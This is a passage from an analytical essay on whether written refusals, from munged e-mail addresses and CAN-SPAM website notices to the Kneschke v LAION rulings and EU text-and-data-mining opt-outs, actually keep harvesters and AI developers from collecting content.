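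This gap long predates language models. Willison (2003), in *HTML entities for email addresses*, told readers not to bother with HTML character codes. Chip Rosenthal had downloaded an off-the-shelf harvesting tool and found that it decoded them, so Willison concluded that an encoded address "may as well be in plain text". He advised people to ask whether they could defeat a technique if they were spammers. That is a sensible way to judge what a determined attacker could do, but it predicted poorly what most harvesters would do. Almost 23 years later, the same character codes blocked 95% of Mortensen's spammers.

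People who kept writing "at" and "dot" in their e-mail addresses were still fairly well protected from bulk harvesting in 2026. Some harvesters learned to decode the common disguises more than 20 years ago, but most of the others never did. Munging is usually described as an arms race, in which people have to invent a better disguise once harvesters learn to decode the old one, but the evidence does not support that as a general account.

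The reason so few harvesters adapted is less certain. When Mortensen's article came up on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, in April 2026, one commenter argued that somebody with a million addresses gains almost nothing from a few dozen more. Another suspected that harvesters do not interpret HTML at all and just take the text on either side of an @ sign. A third suggested that people who disguise their addresses seldom respond to spam, so spammers may have learned to leave them out. All three explanations fit Mortensen's results, but none of the commenters had tested theirs. The first, which depends on how much a collector would gain from the extra work, also agrees with what Shue and colleagues proposed in 2009.

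That gain depends on which addresses the collector wants. The estimates by Huang and colleagues imply that adding a few rules for "at" and "dot" to a plain search would find about 45% more computer scientists' addresses. Someone who wants to send fraudulent messages to academics therefore has a strong reason to use such rules. A spammer who will take any address has much less to gain. Mortensen's results are reassuring mainly about such spammers, while Amsalem and Berger were concerned with attacks on researchers.

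A disguise could also become less effective as more people used it. In *Obfuscating My Contact Email*, Quirk describes encoding the address on his blog after reading that character codes blocked 95% of Mortensen's spammers. Website software can spread a disguise even faster than advice can. Huang and colleagues found that scholars whose pages were on the same server usually presented their addresses in the same way, probably because they shared a template. Cloudflare's automatic encoding covered the addresses of 547 scholars at 112 institutions, and one decoder would work for all of them.

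Harvesters might also begin to decode disguises even if nobody sets out to defeat them. If operators build harvesters around language models for convenience, the software will decode "ada at example dot com" automatically, as it already does with some other disguises. One commenter on Hacker News tried a small model on his own computer with examples from Mortensen's page, and reported that it recovered every address that did not depend on CSS or JavaScript. Nearly all spammers failed to follow Mortensen's written instruction, which suggests that few harvesters used language models by August 2026.

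Spammers could use language models to read munged addresses like Ada's, but their failure to use the software available to them has kept such addresses off their lists. The same failure by AI developers would work against Ada. A developer could use a language model to recognise "Please do not train AI on my essays" in her footer, but if AI developers are equally slow to look for refusals written in ordinary language, her essay will end up in their datasets.

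## Notices and registries meant to stop address harvesting

Munging protects an address without any cooperation from spammers. In the 2000s, American lawmakers and anti-spam campaigners also tried explicitly refusing harvesters permission. Congress gave legal force to a notice on a website and considered a national list of people who wanted no spam. Project Honey Pot put terms of use on its decoy pages. These attempts are a closer precedent for opt-out markers than munging is, because each depended on collectors obeying a refusal or being penalized for ignoring it.

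### A website notice with legal force

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is the main US law on commercial e-mail. It allows unsolicited advertising but requires accurate sender information, a physical address and a way to opt out of further messages. Under one of its provisions, 15 U.S.C. 7704(b), breaking these rules becomes an "aggravated violation" if the spammer used addresses from a website with a particular kind of notice. The statutory text, which appears in Project Honey Pot's *The Law of Spam Harvesting*, requires a plaintiff to show that:

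1. the message already broke the Act's ordinary rules;
2. somebody took the recipient's address from another person's website by automated means;
3. at that time, the site carried a notice that its operator would not give, sell or otherwise transfer addresses to others for sending e-mail; and
4. the defendant, who either sent the message or supplied addresses for it, knew this, or the circumstances fairly implied that he did.

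John Levine, who blogs about e-mail policy, has such a sentence in the footer of his site. In it, the operator only promises not to pass addresses on, and does not tell harvesters to stay away. Because of that promise, the law increases the penalty for some spammers who use addresses taken from the site.

Unlike the EU copyright rule on refusals, the provision does not mention a machine-readable form. Ada could put the notice in her footer in plain English, and it could increase a spammer's liability even if no harvester detected it. The spammer's knowledge might still be hard to prove, because one who had bought a list of a million addresses could say he didn't know where hers came from.

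The notice also has limited legal effect. The text below Project Honey Pot's summary of the law covers only messages that are already unlawful, although the summary says that mail to a harvested address creates liability even if the sender follows all the other rules. If a business harvested Ada's address and sent her an honest advertisement with a working opt-out link, her notice would make no difference under this provision. Even if the message were unlawful, Ada could not sue under the Act, because only government authorities and internet providers can.

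An internet provider can claim up to $25 for each unlawful message, to a maximum of $1 million, or up to $100 with no maximum if the sender information is false. The U.S. Code allows a court to triple the award for an aggravated violation, such as sending unlawful messages to harvested addresses. A spammer who sent 10,000 messages to harvested addresses without an opt-out link could owe $750,000 instead of $250,000. However, a court can also triple the award if the spammer broke the law "willfully and knowingly", so a provider that can prove this has little reason to prove harvesting as well.

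Congress also told the US Sentencing Commission, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition against predatory and abusive commercial e-mail*, to consider heavier sentences for convicted spammers who had harvested addresses from a website without its operator's authorization. That instruction does not mention a notice.

Plaintiffs seem to have used the civil provision very little. Government agencies and internet providers had brought more than 50 cases under the Act by December 2005, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005). The FTC singled out the rules on opt-outs and false sender information as useful to enforcers. It also sued a group of spammers over a different aggravated violation, sending mail through hijacked computers.

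Project Honey Pot's operator sued in April 2007, more than three years after the Act took effect. Project Honey Pot (2007) believed this was the first major US case to include a harvesting claim. It explained that most plaintiffs had lacked the data to prove that anyone had harvested an address. If Ada's address is on her website, in a customer database and in a friend's address book, for example, a spam message does not reveal where the spammer got it.

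### Why the FTC advised against a Do Not Email registry

In the same Act, Congress told the FTC to draw up a plan for a national Do Not Email registry and to explain any concerns about it. The model was the Do Not Call registry, on which Americans had listed over 61.5 million phone numbers by the end of May 2004. In a poll that February, 92% of those who had signed up said they were getting fewer telemarketing calls.

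The FTC concluded in *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) that a registry would not reduce spam and might increase it. To avoid the listed addresses, marketers would need a way to find out which ones were listed, and spammers could use the same information to learn which addresses were real. The FTC warned that spammers would treat the list as a "National Do Spam Registry".

Telephone numbers are less sensitive than e-mail addresses because most are in public directories and a machine can dial every possible number in order. E-mail addresses have no such directory, and guessing them produces many failed deliveries, which lead internet providers to block the sender. A list of working addresses is therefore valuable. The FTC expected people to register 300 million addresses, which would be worth $3 million even at one cent each. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, said it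 would tell its 42 million subscribers not to sign up if marketers received copies of the list.

Companies that hoped to run the registry proposed to keep the list secret. Marketers would send in their mailing lists, and the registry would return them without the registered addresses. If Ada registered ada@example.com, a spammer could submit that address along with adam@example.com and adele@example.com, get only the last two back, and conclude that Ada's address was real. He could do the same with millions of guesses.

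Some of the companies proposed storing the addresses as hashes, which are codes that a computer calculates from text and that nobody can practically turn back into the text. This would protect the list if a hacker stole it, but the same text always produces the same hash, so the spammer could hash his three guesses, submit the codes and see which one was missing from the reply.

Another proposal was to plant secret "canary" addresses in the registry, so that any mail to them would reveal misuse. To be reliable, a canary address would have to be too random for spammers to guess. It would then never be on a list that a spammer submitted, so the canaries would not expose spammers who used the registry to check their guesses. If someone stole an unhashed copy of the registry, mail to the canary addresses would reveal the theft, but only after spammers had every address in it.

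The National Consumers League expected spammers to avoid registered addresses because the penalties would be high and people who had signed up were unlikely to buy anything. The FTC doubted that penalties would deter spammers, because it could seldom find them.

A registry of whole domains, such as example.com, would have avoided the leak, since domain names are already public. Some people the FTC interviewed suggested that domain owners instead state their policy in the technical records computers use to find a domain, which would have been a machine-readable refusal much like robots.txt. The FTC doubted that restating a refusal in a new place would help. Internet providers already had public policies against unsolicited bulk mail, yet spam made up 80% of AOL's incoming mail. Some US states required advertisements to have the label "ADV:" in the subject line, but only 2% of the spam in an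 FTC sample had it.

The FTC also pointed to the United Kingdom, which had banned unsolicited marketing e-mail to individuals in December 2003. Spam rose from 54.9% of British e-mail that month to 60.1% in April 2004. This is weak evidence about the ban's effect, because the share had been rising since the previous June and might have risen faster without the ban. The FTC had stronger evidence on how much work it takes to find spammers. One large internet provider had analysed over 45 million spam messages in 2003 and linked about 2.6 million of them to a responsible person. It gathered enough information to sue or formally warn 91 spammers, which took about 133 hours of legal work for each.

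Jon Praed, a lawyer who specialised in suing spammers, had argued that a registry would at least create a violation that was easy to prove. The FTC answered that it already had enough legal grounds for suing spammers but had trouble finding them. Telephone companies keep billing records of which number placed each call, and investigators can use those records. E-mail had no equivalent, because a sender could put almost any return address on a message.

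For this reason, the FTC wanted domain-level authentication before any registry. Such authentication lets a mail server check whether a message that appears to come from example.com was really sent through that domain. The check does not identify the person who wrote the message, but investigators can then ask the domain's operator for account and payment records. The FTC proposed to hold a summit on authentication, let the industry develop a standard, and require one by law if necessary. It would consider a registry only if spam remained a serious problem after these steps.

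The two registries would have recorded much the same refusal, and people could ignore either one. The FTC said Do Not Call succeeded largely because most telemarketers were law-abiding businesses with reputations to protect, and investigators could trace the others. In this respect, an AI developer whose crawler uses its own name is more like a telemarketer, while one whose crawler is disguised as an ordinary browser is more like a spammer. Refusing is also less risky for Ada's essay than for her e-mail address, because registering the address would confirm to a spammer that it works, while a refusal in the footer of a public page gives a crawler's operator little to exploit.

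### Terms of use that no person was meant to see

Project Honey Pot tried to bind harvesters by contract. According to the computing magazine ;login:, volunteers installed its script on their websites and added links to it that visitors could not see but programs would follow. Each page the script produced carried a set of terms and a bait address.

The website of ISMP Canada, a medication safety organisation, has a page that appears to belong to the project. The page's terms apply to anyone who visits "in any manner", and they treat crawlers, harvesters and other programs as agents of whoever controls, writes or uses them. Addresses on the site are "provided for human visitors alone", and the visitor agrees that each is worth at least $50. Harvesting the bait address, passing it on or writing to it counts as both accepting the terms and breaking them. Visitors also consent to lawsuits in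 the home state of the website's administrative contact.

A contract claim could have avoided some of the limits of CAN-SPAM. Project Honey Pot suggested that the terms might allow individuals to sue, and they do not require a message to be unlawful under the Act. The terms also describe the addresses as intellectual property, while the Act's harvesting provision states that it creates no ownership in addresses.

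I doubt a court would enforce such terms, because a judge would have to accept that a harvester's operator had agreed, through his software, to conditions that neither he nor the software had read. Nearly all the visitors to these pages were programs. A program that extracts the text of the ISMP Canada page gets it in vertical strips, with stray letters between some of the words, and would have difficulty identifying it as terms of use.

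### Suing harvesters without their names

Unspam Technologies, the Utah company behind Project Honey Pot, filed its suit in a federal court in Virginia on 26 April 2007, with Praed as its lawyer. It sought more than $1 billion from "John Does", the name US courts use for defendants whom the plaintiff cannot yet identify. They included anyone behind 2,593,657 network addresses, according to the press release in Türk-İnternet's *Project Honey Pot Suit Seeks $1B+ from Spammers* (2007).

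Unspam had unusually good evidence of harvesting, because its bait addresses revealed which network addresses had collected them. But Redmond Channel Partner's *Lawsuit Targets 'Spam Harvesters'* (2007) reported that Unspam had not been able to link these network addresses to any person. So when Project Honey Pot counts a harvester as "identified", it may not know who runs it.

Praed planned to subpoena internet providers for their customers' names, which was a reasonable strategy. Aaron Kornblum, a Microsoft attorney, had written in 2005 that suing John Does and then demanding records from third parties was an effective way to unmask spammers. Unspam's case was harder in at least one respect. Krebs (2007), in *Major Anti-Spam Lawsuit to Be Filed in Virginia*, reported that the complaint covered over 15,000 network addresses involved in harvesting, and that only 22% of them were in the United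 States. Even a subpoena to a U.S. provider might lead only to the owner of an infected computer that somebody else controlled.

The suit seems to have ended without a ruling on any of this. *Is SOPA's "Follow the Money" Meme Infecting Anti-Spam Litigation?*, a legal blog post about a later case, says that Project Honey Pot had voluntarily withdrawn a couple of earlier Virginia suits, apparently before any court proceedings. These were probably the 2007 suit and a second one against unknown spammers, which Dark Reading's *Project Honey Pot Files Lawsuit Against Spammers* (2009) describes. The blog post says there may have been private settlements but mentions no evidence of any.

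In 2011, Unspam sued two individuals and several foreign banks that had allegedly processed payments for online pharmacies that advertised through spam. The court dismissed one of the individuals because Unspam had not served him with the lawsuit, and Unspam dropped the other, suggesting that he was a victim. The court also dismissed the banks because it considered their links with Virginia too remote. In May 2013, an appeals court agreed that American courts had no jurisdiction over four of them, according to Justia's *Unspam Technologies v. Chernuk* (2013).

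A notice can bind a collector only if someone can identify him and bring him before a court. Six years after its first suit, Unspam could show which page a harvester had visited and when, which is more than Ada could show about a developer that took her essay from Common Crawl. But Unspam still did not know who the harvesters were, and the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Unspam Technologies, Inc. v. Chernuk* lists them among the parties as "John Doe(s)." Unspam knew the banks' names but could not make them answer to an American court.

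## Kneschke v LAION: whether a sentence in English is machine-readable

Unlike Unspam, the German photographer Robert Kneschke knew whom to sue and could sue in his own country. LAION, a German non-profit association, had copied one of his pictures and published a dataset that included a link to it. The website that offered the picture had prohibited automated downloading in a sentence of plain English, so the courts could consider whether such a sentence has legal effect under EU copyright law.

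### What EU law asks of a refusal

In 2019 the EU adopted a copyright directive with two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital content to find patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research, and rightholders cannot refuse. Article 4 lets anyone, including a company, copy works they can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has refused. The directive calls this refusal a rights reservation. If there is no valid reservation, a developer relying on Article 4 needs no permission and owes no payment.

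Article 4(3) requires rightholders to make the reservation expressly and, for content on the public web, "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The words "such as" suggest that other means might be acceptable. Recital 18, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, allows only machine-readable means for online content, but its examples are "metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service".

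A recital guides the interpretation of an article but cannot override it, and lawyers read this one in two ways. On the generous reading, website terms always count as machine-readable because the legislators listed them. On the strict reading, they count only if a machine can act on them, which is doubtful for terms that a lawyer wrote as prose. Ada's footer sentence, "Please do not train AI on my essays", would probably pass on the generous reading, but on the strict one its validity would depend on what software can do with it.

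Each member state had to write the article into its own law, and the results differ. Under Section 44b of the German Copyright Act, a reservation for online works is effective only if it is machine-readable. The section omits the article's "such as" and does not mention website terms. The Dutch act keeps "such as". A French decree of 2022 accepts a refusal by any means, including a website's terms of use. Ada's sentence would therefore have a good chance of being effective in France and a weaker one in Germany, at least until the EU's Court of Justice settles how all member states must read the article.

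### The photograph and clause 18

Kneschke had licensed his picture to a stock photo agency, which showed a watermarked copy on bigstockphoto.com. From at least 13 January 2021, the site's terms listed restrictions under the words "YOU MAY NOT". According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, item 18 began "Use automated programs, applets, bots or the like to access the website". It covered any content on the site and any purpose, such as downloading, indexing, scraping and caching.

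In the second half of 2021, LAION took an existing dataset of image links and descriptions and downloaded each image from its link. It then used software to discard pairs whose description did not match the image. The result was LAION-5B, a free public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. As the law firm CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* explains, it contains links and descriptions but not the images.

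The dispute was therefore about the copy that LAION made to compare Kneschke's picture with its description. Neither court had to decide whether Article 4 also covers the later training of a generative model. LAION's software was also unlikely to find a refusal, because it requested an image at an address it already had, while the refusal was in item 18 of the agency's terms.

Kneschke argued that LAION could not rely on the exception, because AI training makes it possible to replace human authors or undercut them with a free substitute. In case the court found that it could, he also relied on item 18. According to the text of the first judgment published by Dalloz Actualité (2024), he argued that the agency's refusal was machine-readable and that it counted as his own because the agency sold the picture on his behalf.

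### Two Hamburg courts on one sentence

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025) describes the ruling as the first public German court decision on text and data mining in machine learning. The court relied on the research exception. It regarded the creation of a free dataset for AI training as scientific research, even though companies could use the dataset too.

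The judges discussed whether item 18 was a valid reservation, although they did not have to decide this. *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), a Dutch annotation of the judgment, notes their passing remark that a licence holder can validly make the reservation. They also thought that a reservation in natural language could be machine-readable, because AI can now interpret such text. They pointed to the EU's AI Act, under which developers are expected to use state-of-the-art technologies to identify reservations. It seemed inconsistent to them that developers could use the exception to build models that understand text but would not have to use such models to understand a refusal.

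The Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, according to its press release *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025). The court agreed that he could rely on the agency's reservation, because photographers who sell through an agency accept that it will license their pictures on its own terms. It also agreed that item 18 covered what LAION had done, even though the item did not mention text and data mining. But it decided that the reservation was not machine-readable.

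The appeal judges required that software be able to interpret the words, not just capture them, so that an automated process would skip the protected content. They based this requirement on the German legislature's explanation of section 44b, which says that mining of online content must be able to run automatically. That would be impossible if a person first had to read every site's terms.

Software could easily capture item 18, since the text was in the agency's terms and in its website's source code. A program can find the word "bots" with the same kind of search that a harvester uses to find the @ sign. Working out the meaning is harder, because the prohibition is in the heading, separated from item 18 by 17 other items, and item 18 on its own reads like an instruction to use bots. The clause also forbids indexing, although a photo agency presumably wants search engines to list its pictures,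 so even a careful human reader might wonder how literally to take it.

The court found that Kneschke had not shown that technology able to interpret such text existed in the second half of 2021. It noted that generative AI systems with this ability were not released until the end of 2022. The finding is debatable, because a developer in 2021 could have written a rule to skip every site whose terms contained "bots" or "scraping". That rule would have respected Kneschke's refusal, but it would also have skipped sites that welcomed bots, and it would not have interpreted the text in the sense the court meant.

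According to CMS, the party relying on the exception must prove that no valid reservation existed, so the burden of proof initially fell on LAION. But the rightholder must first state that there was a reservation and explain what form it took and, where necessary, why a machine could read it. Kneschke's case failed on this last point. If Ada sued over her footer, she would need evidence that the sentence was there and of what software could do with it when the developer copied her essay.

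He was not entitled to payment either. heise's *AI Training* quotes the judgment as calling this "the result of the legislative decision" to exempt such uses from any duty to pay.

LAION would have won even if item 18 had been a valid reservation, because the Higher Regional Court also applied the research exception, which HLC's case tracker entry *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* describes as "broad and unrestricted". LAION qualified because it was a non-profit association, gave its results away and aimed to produce future knowledge. A company that trains a commercial model on Ada's essay would find those conditions much harder to meet, so the validity of her reservation could decide the case.

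The Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal because the legal questions were of fundamental importance. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case (I ZR 281/25) on 3 September 2026. *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026), a dpa-AFX news agency report, said the hearing concerned the copyright rules for building AI datasets. Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* treated it as the first hearing of its kind. The case was still undecided in early December. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the ruling, but no other outlet seems to have reported that date. The judges could decide the case on the research exception alone and leave open whether plain English counts as machine-readable.

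### Amsterdam, Copenhagen and Luxembourg

Courts elsewhere have also disagreed. In *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, decided on 30 October 2024, Dutch publishers objected to a news-aggregation service that automatically reused their feeds. According to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*, the Amsterdam District Court treated recital 18 as binding and required reservations on the public web to use metadata, tags or other technical means. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) describes the ruling a little differently, saying that the court did not insist on any particular standard but required that automated systems be able to detect and process the reservation in practice.

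A year later, the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court accepted a ban on scraping and data mining in a website's privacy or data policy. It was enough for the court that the policy was an ordinary web page anyone could open. As Open Future puts it, the decision effectively treats public online access as machine readability. Almost any sentence on a website would then qualify, including Ada's. Neither the Dutch nor the Danish case concerned AI training.

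The EU's Court of Justice could settle the disagreement, but it may not get the chance in its first case on generative AI. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), reports that he considers the questions about training inadmissible. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and in his view training is not an "online use" of the kind that press publishers' special right covers.

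Szpunar nevertheless discussed training and concluded that the text and data mining exception generally permits it. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he names robots.txt as a common way to refuse and also accepts Google-Extended, a name that site owners can put in robots.txt to keep their content out of Google's AI training. Even a reservation in terms of use may be enough, provided that current crawlers reliably interpret it. He considers uniform standards ideal and expects them to come.

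That passage gives Ada some hope, but not much to rely on. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges, who had only begun deliberating in November. Szpunar (2026) also warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. Cornelißen's summary is a short article for IT professionals, produced with help from AI, and the exact wording of a condition like "reliably understand" would matter a great deal in court.

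| Court or adviser | Date | Is a refusal in ordinary language enough? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Court of Hamburg | September 2024 | Generally yes, if machines can interpret it | Passing remark |
| Amsterdam District Court | October 2024 | Only if automated systems can detect and process it | Not about AI training |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | Yes, on a public web page | Not about AI training |
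| Higher Regional Court of Hamburg | December 2025 | Not in 2021 | Under appeal |
| Advocate General Szpunar | November 2026 | Possibly, if current crawlers reliably understand it | Not binding |

Szpunar treats websites that don't refuse AI use differently depending on how the AI company uses them. For training, the exception applies unless the publisher has opted out. But he rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open implicitly agree to let chatbots retrieve them to answer questions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. One of his reasons, according to Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, was that refusing can harm the publisher. Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them in robots.txt may become harder to find in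 search results.

Schrepel, who writes about competition law, thinks Szpunar did not take this point far enough. He argues that a publisher is in a weak bargaining position if it may lose most of its readers by refusing the chatbot, while the chatbot can use another publisher's article. This objection applies less to training, because Google-Extended lets a site refuse training without leaving Google's search results. An ordinary sentence in the terms doesn't affect search either, unless its wording is as broad as item 18's.

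### Standard formats or ordinary sentences

On appeal, LAION made a good case for standard formats. It argued that a restriction is machine-readable only if software can find, understand and correctly classify it without a risk of misinterpretation. A robots.txt file is trivial to find because it has the same name and location on every site. Terms of use can be behind a link called "Legal", in a PDF or in several contradictory versions, and a crawler that only downloads images may never find them.

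Classifying a refusal is hard even for software that reads well. "No commercial use" may or may not rule out training a free model. Many lawyers consider "All rights reserved" too general to count as an express refusal of mining. Paul Keller, who wrote Open Future's analysis, argues that all formats, including website terms, need a shared vocabulary so that a refusal means the same thing to everyone who processes it. Keller has a stake in this solution because he edits the IETF's draft vocabulary, but the agency's clause does illustrate the problem.

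Errors also add up at this scale. If a crawler visited 40 million websites and a language model misread the terms of 1% of them, the developer would misclassify 400,000 sites. Some owners would have a valid reservation ignored, and others would be left out of datasets in which they were happy to appear.

Supporters of plain language can answer that cost, at least, is no longer much of an obstacle. If the terms of each of those sites come to 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), the crawler's operator would have to run 200 billion tokens through a model. At ten cents per million tokens, this would cost $20,000. These figures are invented, and finding the terms would add to the cost, but the total would be small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

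They can also appeal to the recital, which lists terms and conditions, and almost all such terms were prose in 2019. Many rightholders also have no control over a standard format. Kneschke could not edit the robots.txt file of the agency's website, and a novelist who posts a chapter on a social network can't edit the network's. Such people can often refuse only in a caption or in the text itself.

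There has also been no single standard to follow. When the Higher Regional Court ruled, Cloudflare had recently introduced a set of signals with separate categories for AI training, AI input and search. A group of mainly American publishers had just released Really Simple Licensing, which uses robots.txt to direct crawlers to a licence file. TDMRep and TDM·AI were designed for EU reservations, and the image and media standards IPTC PLUS and C2PA had their own opt-outs. The IETF's draft defined only two terms, and neither was close to consensus. A rightholder could choose a machine-readable format that a particular developer did not support.

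The shared robots.txt signal proposed in October 2026 weakens that last argument, because it should let a site owner refuse training by four large developers in two lines of text. Keller had warned, however, that individual platforms and vendors might set the standard, and that new intermediaries could use opt-outs to charge for access to the open web. The developers also have an interest in the outcome, because if courts accept only standard formats, everyone who writes a refusal in another form loses the right to object.

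Ada can refuse in robots.txt and also in her footer, with a sentence that explicitly mentions text and data mining and AI training. If a court accepts plain English as machine-readable, she could rely on the footer, and otherwise she would still have robots.txt. The two should agree, because a developer could otherwise cite a permissive robots.txt as evidence that the written prohibition was not serious.

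### What developers have promised to look for

Copyright law determines whether Ada's reservation is valid. Separately, Article 53 of the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a copyright policy that enables them to identify and comply with reservations under Article 4(3), "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The Regional Court used this phrase to support accepting plain language. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar points to this duty as a way for rightholders to check whether a developer respected their refusal. The summary need not list every small website, so it is a weak check for someone like Ada.

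The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. In Measure 1.3, signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 describes it. They also commit to respecting other machine-readable protocols if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used by rightholders and generally agreed in discussions at EU level. The measure does not commit signatories to look for opt-out sentences in a website's terms of use.

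Measure 1.3 leaves rightholders free to reserve their rights in any other appropriate manner. A footer sentence could therefore be a valid reservation that no signatory has promised to look for. A developer might keep every commitment in the Code and still infringe Ada's copyright, and she would have to go to court to prove it. The commitment also concerns the crawlers that signatories run or commission, so if a signatory takes Ada's essay from a dataset that someone else collected, whether her reservation counts depends on ordinary copyright law.

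In December 2025 the European Commission was consulting on which protocols to put on the list of generally agreed protocols. For site owners, inclusion matters more than technical merit, because signatories have to respect a listed protocol and can ignore an obscure one. The process had apparently not produced a complete set of common standards by November 2026, when Szpunar still described them as forthcoming. Robots.txt is the only format that Measure 1.3 mentions by name.

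### When the software improves

The Higher Regional Court judged the agency's clause by the technology of 2021, so its ruling may be a poor guide to whether a sentence crawled today is machine-readable. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same conclusion on identical facts from 2025. If Ada has had the same sentence in her footer since 2020, it may have been invalid against a crawler in 2021 but valid against one in 2026. A developer that now downloads the 2021 version of her page from Common Crawl makes a new copy, and she could argue that a court should judge her sentence by today's technology. The Hamburg courts did not have to consider that situation.

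Much then depends on whether a court considers what available technology can do or what current crawlers can do. Language models could interpret "Please do not train AI on my essays" long before December 2026, so Ada should easily pass a test based on available technology. Szpunar's condition, as Cornelißen reports it, concerns what current crawlers reliably understand. If crawler operators are as slow to process ordinary sentences as harvesters were to decode "at" and "dot", they would benefit from that test, because refusals their crawlers failed to read would remain invalid. The AI Act's reference to state-of-the-art technologies is a good reason for a court to prefer the test based on available technology.

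On either test, disguising a refusal like a munged address is a bad idea. Suppose Ada posts her "No AI training" notice as a distorted picture, meant to be legible to people but not to programs. If the disguise works, no machine can interpret her reservation, so under German law it has no effect and a developer may copy her essay without asking. If a program can read the picture after all, the reservation may be valid, but Ada would have to persuade a German court that software could readily understand it, and a plain sentence would have worked as well. A French court might be more lenient, since the decree accepts a refusal by any means.

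## Badges, footers, terms pages and canary strings

Courts have ruled on only a handful of written refusals, but people have been adding them to their work for years, as pictures, status updates, licence lines and clauses in terms of use. Few of these notices are likely to have kept anything out of a training set. People often addressed them to someone other than an AI developer, and processing tends to separate even a correctly addressed notice from the work.

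### Four notices and what followed

ArtStation is a portfolio site for artists who work on games and films. When AI-generated pictures began to appear on its home page in December 2022, its users uploaded a protest image to their portfolios, usually a red prohibition sign over the letters "AI". According to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators*, users had posted it thousands of times within a week, and it dominated the trending page.

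80 Level's *ArtStation Responds to the "No to AI-Generated Images" Protest* reports that the artists demanded that ArtStation remove AI content. This was a request to the platform rather than to a crawler's operator, so the image was not really an opt-out. Some people still hoped it would affect the models directly. Many users of image generators added "Trending on Artstation" to their prompts to get better pictures, as The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation* (2022) explains, so a trending page full of logos might have seemed able to spoil the results. Futurism called this idea disinformation, because developers had already trained models such as Stable Diffusion on older data.

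The protest image mattered mainly because ArtStation's staff read it and created a marker that software could read. Moderators removed copies of the image, and the company said that mass posting broke its terms of service. But by 16 December it had also introduced a "NoAI" tag, a piece of HTML that artists could use to ask AI developers to leave a work out. PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs* says artists could switch it on for a whole portfolio, while Artnet News says they had to tag each work separately. Many were still unhappy because any work without the tag remained available by default.

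The "Goodbye Meta AI" post of September 2024 spread much further. It claimed that an attorney had advised everyone to post it and that silence would count as consent, and it refused Meta permission to use the poster's data and photos. More than 500,000 people shared it on Instagram, according to Time, often as a screenshot. Meta labelled such posts false and linked to a fact-check. A Meta spokesperson told the BBC that sharing it "does not count as a valid form of objection," according to The Quint.

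Users had accepted Meta's terms when they joined, and nobody can cancel those terms by posting a notice, as the fact-checking site Snopes had pointed out that May about a similar message. Meta had its own procedure for objections. It had told European users about its AI plans and let them opt out, because European rules required this, but it sent no such notice to users in Australia, India or the United States. Griffin (2024) warned that even the official objection might not change anything. Making an account private was more useful, since Meta said it did not train on private posts. The viral post was right, however, that Meta used the public posts of people who said nothing.

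On Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums, some users end every comment with a link labelled "Anti Commercial-AI license". It leads to a standard Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial sharing with credit. The licence permits uses that copyright law would otherwise forbid, but under its own terms it does not restrict uses that the law already allows. A developer whose copying falls under the EU's exception for text and data mining can therefore ignore its conditions. The label may have more legal effect than the licence, because a court might read "Anti Commercial-AI" as an express refusal.

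Book publishers have used more careful wording. In October 2024 Penguin Random House began adding a notice to the copyright pages of new books and reprints, forbidding the use of any part of the book to train AI. The notice also cites the EU directive and expressly reserves the work from its text and data mining exception. It would be hard to misunderstand, but it appears on only one page of the book.

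### How often websites refuse in words

In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) measured how common the different kinds of refusal are on websites. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (about 1.3%) published an opt-out from AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

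| Form of refusal | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Rules for named AI crawlers, or Cloudflare's Content Signals, in robots.txt | The main form in over 93% of opt-outs in every country |
| TDMRep, a format for EU rights reservations | The main form in at most 1.73% of opt-outs |
| Plain-language statement with no machine-readable signal | 0.41% to 2.47% of opt-outs, but 4.51% in Slovakia |
| Opt-out in terms of use | 0.005% to 0.092% of responding sites |

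Slovakia is an exception because one vendor put the same file, ai.txt, on many sites. Even if the Slovak share applied everywhere, only about 2,070 sites, or fewer than one in 1,600, would rely on a plain-language statement.

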